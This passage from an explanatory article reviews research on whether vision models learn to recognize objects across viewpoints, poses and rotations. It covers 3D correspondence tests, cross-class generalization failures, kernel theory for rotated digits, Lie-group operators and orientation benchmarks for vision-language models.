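Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, tested viewpoint more directly, using photographs of real objects from angles up to 90 degrees apart. They stored labeled patches from some views and used the closest matches to label the patches of new views. They then scored how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. With four stored views, one every 30 degrees, a small version of DINOv3 scored 0.809, the best of seven models. With a single stored view, all seven did worse, but DINOv3 fell only to 0.773. The score measures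 how accurately a model outlines an object, so it does not show how often the model would name the object correctly.

A model trained on many views of the same scenes has performed about as well as people on a test of 3D shape perception. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) gave people and models three images, two of one object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and asked them to pick the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model, VGGT, scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's first stage of processing, scored only 28.5 on its own.

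VGGT had no training on this task, and the test included abstract shapes as well as familiar objects. This is good evidence that a model can learn to match an object across viewpoints. Matching two views of a chair is easier in one respect than naming the chair, though, because the model can compare the views directly. The result also cannot be attributed to varied images alone, because VGGT's training objective changed along with its data. It learned to predict the camera's position and the distance to each point in the scene. Three other models that Bonnen and colleagues tested had also learned from multiple views, but none reached the human level.

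## The case that models must learn how objects change

Varied training images helped the models in the 2022 study when every class included some varied objects. But no dataset can show every kind of object in every pose, so seeing buses in different poses should ideally teach a model something about how a tipped-over chair looks. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether models can apply what they learn about variation in one class to another, and the models mostly could not.

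The researchers picked 27 of the 54 classes at random and varied one factor for half of the objects in each. The other 27 classes appeared only at canonical values. After finetuning, accuracy was on average 50.0 points lower for the classes that had not varied than for those that had.

Bouchacourt and colleagues compare this figure with the average gap of −20.4 after training without variation, and conclude that varying only some classes makes models generalize even worse. But according to the table captions, the new figure is a difference between two groups of classes, so the two figures measure different things. The conclusion still holds for four of the five factors. Even if the models had recognized every object in the varied classes, a 50-point difference would mean they recognized at most 50% of the objects in the others.

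| What changes | Difference between the two groups | Highest possible accuracy, unvaried classes | Accuracy when no class varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | −60.3 | 39.7 | 32.7 |
| Lighting color | −49.7 | 50.3 | 79.5 |
| Size | −47.9 | 52.1 | 62.5 |
| Background | −46.2 | 53.8 | 60.6 |
| Position | −45.9 | 54.1 | 76.4 |

For pose, the upper limit is inconclusive. But if the varied classes scored 63.8%, as the models did when half of the objects in every class varied, the other classes would have scored only about 4%, compared with about 2% for guessing.

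The choice of model made little difference, with results ranging from −45.1 for SimCLR to −54.2 for iBot with ImageNet-21k pretraining. More pretraining data did not help either. The four models with both ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k versions averaged −50.6 and −50.7 respectively, and CLIP scored −53.9.

The models did noticeably better only on classes very similar to one of the varied classes, and they did worse on very dissimilar ones. The researchers measured similarity with word embeddings, which reflect how people use the class names, so the measure is only a rough guide to which objects look alike. They concluded that the field should develop "explicit mechanisms" for generalizing across classes.

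### Unusual light as a clue to the class

A likely cause, which the paper does not test, is that the variation itself became a clue. Suppose that buses and 26 other classes appear in green light during training, and chairs never do. Green light is then evidence that an object is not a chair. If shape and light are independent within each class, the best classifier for the training images follows

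P(class | shape, light) ∝ P(class) × P(shape | class) × P(light | class).

For chairs in green light the last term is zero, so this classifier would rule out "chair" however much the object looked like one. Ruling it out is correct for the training images but wrong for the test images.

This would explain why the models lost so much accuracy on lighting color and position, which they had handled well before. It also fits the results of linear evaluation, where the average difference, excluding MAE, was again about −50. Linear evaluation trains only the final classifier, so the loss must come from there. If the explanation is right, the models should mostly have mistaken unvaried objects for members of the varied classes, but the paper does not break down the errors.

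A similar experiment in *PUG* had mixed results. Its *PUG: Animals* dataset shows 70 animals in every combination of 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, 215,040 images in all. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds reached 80% accuracy on the other 14. When the researchers showed it some of the animals against every background, accuracy on the held-out images fell, as we would expect if the model used backgrounds as clues to the animal.

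Textures had the opposite effect. In this dataset, changing an animal's texture means covering its body with a material such as grass or asphalt. Accuracy on held-out textures improved when at least 10 animals appeared in every texture during training. Perhaps the network had relied on each animal's usual coat, and training on the altered animals made it rely on shape instead. So variation in some classes can improve accuracy on others without any special mechanism, at least for some factors.

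### Rotated digits

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, offer a theory of why ordinary networks struggle to apply a change learned from some classes to new ones. They began with MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They rotated every digit to eight evenly spaced angles and trained networks on these images, leaving out the upright images of one digit, such as 5. The other nine digits appeared at every angle, so a network that had learned how rotation works could have recognized an upright 5.

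A multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did considerably worse on the missing images than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more angles did.

To explain this, Perin and Deny treated the networks as infinitely wide. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts an image's label from its similarity to the training images. The network's architecture determines how the method measures similarity.

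In the simplest case there are two digits, each at *N* angles. Label one digit +1 and the other −1, and arrange the 2*N* images in a ring so that the digits alternate. The theory assumes that the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are around the ring. A Fourier transform then splits the matrix of similarities, *K*, into waves of different frequencies, each with a strength λ. If the network trains on every image but one, its error on the missing image is

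error = (1/λ<sub>N</sub>) / (average of 1/λ over all the waves),

where λ<sub>N</sub> is the strength of the fastest wave. In words, the error is the inverse strength of the fastest wave divided by the average inverse strength. The fastest wave matters because it switches between +1 and −1 at every step, exactly as the labels do.

The formula follows from the standard expression for the error on a left-out point *i*, which is (*K*⁻¹*y*)ᵢ / (*K*⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where *y* is the list of labels. Since *y* has the same pattern as the fastest wave, *K*⁻¹*y* equals *y*/λ<sub>N</sub>. Every diagonal entry of *K*⁻¹ equals the average of 1/λ. The predicted class is right when the error is below 1 and wrong when it is above 1.

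For example, suppose each digit has two angles. Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.2 to the other image of the same digit, and 0.5 to both images of the other digit. The four strengths are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, so the error is 5/1.99, or about 2.5, and the network chooses the wrong digit. If the similarity between different digits drops to 0.1, the strengths become 1.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. The error then drops to about 0.95, which is just low enough for the network to choose the right digit.

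The error is therefore small when the classes are well separated and the rotations are spaced closely enough that the missing image has near neighbors of the same class. Neither condition requires the network to learn anything general about rotation. In the experiments, accuracy rose gradually with the number of angles, without the sudden jump that might suggest a network had learned a general rule.

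Engineers can design an architecture to handle some changes, but they have to know those changes in advance. A convolutional network that averages over the whole image in its last layer gives the same output wherever a digit appears, so it generalized perfectly to positions missing from its training data.

The theory covers supervised training and is exact only for infinitely wide networks under idealized conditions. In these networks the measure of similarity stays fixed during training, but real networks change their representations as they learn. Perin and Deny accept that this change might let real networks learn such rules in some cases. Networks of ordinary size behaved much as the theory predicted, but only on images of 28 by 28 pixels.

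### Learning the change itself

In the same month as the robustness study, three of its four authors posted *Robust Self-Supervised Learning with Lie Groups* (Ibrahim, Bouchacourt and Morcos, 2022), which offers a possible remedy. They trained models to represent changes of pose instead of ignoring them, which is a form of equivariance. A Lie group is a continuous family of transformations, such as all the rotations of an object. Their method has four steps.

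1. The model encodes two views of the same object as representations *z* and *z*′.
2. A small network compares them and infers a list of numbers, *t*₁ to *t<sub>d</sub>*, that describes the change.
3. The program computes an operator, *g* = exp(Σ *t<sub>k</sub>L<sub>k</sub>*), from matrices *L<sub>k</sub>* that the model learns and uses for every object.
4. The program applies *g* to *z*, and training brings the result close to *z*′.

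Here exp is the matrix exponential, exp(*M*) = *I* + *M* + *M*²/2 + *M*³/6 + …, where *I* is the identity matrix. For example, rotation in a plane needs only one matrix, *L*, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Then exp(*tL*) is the matrix with rows (cos *t*, −sin *t*) and (sin *t*, cos *t*). When *t* is π/2, or 90°, it moves the point (1, 0) to (0, 1). *L* sets the kind of change and *t* sets the amount, so the same *L* can produce a turn of 10° or 90°, and two turns of 45° combine into one of 90°. In the models, the matrices are larger and act on representations, and the model has to learn what change each one produces.

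A model could reach a trivial solution by giving both views the same representation and learning an operator that does nothing. To prevent this, training also pushes *z*′ away from *z* and from the representations of other objects.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on nearly 500,000 rendered images of objects from 52 classes. They added the operator to three pretrained models, including VICReg, a self-supervised model that learns to match altered copies of an image. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly when half of the later, supervised training data showed unusual poses. The "known objects" had appeared in training only in typical poses.

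| Model | Known objects in new poses | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, finetuned | 53.0 | 30.7 |
| MAE with the operator, finetuned | 66.7 | 41.0 |
| VICReg, linear evaluation | 72.9 | 60.8 |
| VICReg with the operator, linear evaluation | 80.5 | 62.0 |
| SimCLR, finetuned | 70.2 | 61.1 |
| SimCLR with paired views, finetuned | 70.7 | 61.8 |
| SimCLR with the operator, finetuned | 70.9 | 61.8 |

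With the operator, MAE gained more than 10 points on both tests. But the ordinary MAE had no information about which images showed the same object, so part of the gain could come from the pairing. The SimCLR experiment separates the two effects by including a version without the operator that was trained on the same pairs to represent both views alike. After finetuning, SimCLR with the operator was only 0.2 points better than this version on known objects and no better on new ones. Under linear evaluation, its advantage was larger: 4.8 points on known objects and 1.0 on new ones. Even ordinary SimCLR did better than MAE with the operator, so MAE's large gains may partly reflect its weak starting point.

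On ImageNet photographs, the operator raised MAE's accuracy by 3.94 points, from 63.61% to 67.55%. On randomly rotated versions of the photographs, it raised accuracy by only 2.62 points, from 34.50% to 37.12%. Better handling of rotation should have helped more with the rotated photographs, so something else probably explains part of the improvement.

The method needs paired views of each object and an estimate of how much the views differ. Video can supply both, since the number of frames between two images gives a rough measure of the change. The main tests held out objects and poses, but not whole classes that had appeared only upright, so they don't show whether the operator solves the problem found in the experiment with 27 classes. Perin and Deny write that methods based on paired views or learned operators generalize "somewhat" to new classes.

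The paper's largest test used ImageNet. Later work has pursued the same broad aim on a larger scale with other methods. For example, VGGT learned camera positions from many views of the same scenes. This work does not show how well the Lie operator would scale.

### Recognizing a turned object and knowing how it has turned

A model could recognize a chair from any side without representing which side is in view. In several tests from 2026, vision-language models did poorly at reporting an object's orientation.

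*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of product photographs taken on a turntable. GPT-5.4 was 97.9% accurate at detecting whether an object had turned. It scored 40.3% at judging whether the turn was less than, equal to or greater than 90°, compared with 93.3% for people and 33.3% for guessing. It scored 53.1% at classifying turns as small, medium or large, compared with 88.9% for people. When three open models had to choose the exact angle, at least 91.8% of their answers were 0°, 90° or 180°. That share did not fall when the researchers removed the images, so the preference for these angles seems to come largely from language.

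In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to name the direction of a 15° rotation in six cases. It answered "right" in four cases and was correct in only one, so the correct answer may have been luck. They also tested Gemini 3 Pro and describe similar failures across the models, but they break down the results only for GPT-5.2.

In their larger and more informative experiment, GPT-5.2 had to find which of three stacks of cubes was not a rotated copy of another stack. It solved 50% of the puzzles, compared with about 79% for people in an earlier study. A tool that rotated the stacks on request raised its score to at most 62.5%. When the tool could also reset every stack to a standard orientation, the score reached 97.5%. GPT-5.2 could compare the shapes once they were aligned, but it had trouble working out how to align them.

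Some models encode more about orientation than their answers show. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) trained linear models to predict angles from the image encoders of four open vision-language models. The average error was below 3°, although the vision-language models themselves failed to give the angles. However, the researchers trained and tested each linear model on the same picture at different angles, so it may have learned only how that picture changes.

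Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their linear models on new objects. For small, medium and large turns, the linear models scored 17 to 19 points higher than the three open models' own answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For exact angles, the scores were about equal. A wrong answer about orientation is therefore weak evidence that a model's visual representation lacks the information.

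### How much varied data could cover

Supporters of the data-based approach can reply that recognition does not require this ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly matched people at naming rotated objects but did poorly on a detailed test of orientation. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on more than 33,000 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33.0% on the questions about precise orientation, where random answers would score 16.5% and the best model reached 45.0%. On broader questions, such as whether a car faces the camera, the best score was 54.2%.

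More training data also improved these scores. Tasnim and colleagues finetuned a small model on 27,000 of their examples, and its accuracy on new examples rose by 37 to 43 points. Some of that gain may come from the model learning the format of the questions. Results on eight tests from other benchmarks varied more, with a gain of 27 points on one and less than 3 points on four.

Broad data could also weaken the false clues that arise when only some classes vary. In the 2022 experiment, half the classes never appeared in unusual light. Most common classes in a large web collection probably appear in many conditions, so unusual light would be a weak clue to the class. Perin and Deny's theory also predicts better results from denser sampling, and they accept that very large datasets may be enough for some problems.

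Some equivariance may appear without a special operator. *PUG* tested nine vision-language models by changing the background behind different animals and checking whether the representations moved in the same direction each time. It found evidence of equivariance to background changes.

Models that learn about viewpoint directly still need varied data. Hayashi and Hirata found that VGGT correctly identified every left or right turn in a controlled test but failed on most sideways tilts of more than 30°. They attribute the failures to its training on mostly upright scenes.

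The number of combinations makes the data-based approach difficult. Perin and Deny expect generalization to become harder as the number of possible changes grows. They compare the problem to that of a child who handles toys in every pose but sees heavy furniture from only a few angles. A model that could apply what it learned from the toys to furniture would need far fewer pictures of overturned furniture. The practical benefit depends on how many classes real training collections show in only a few conditions.
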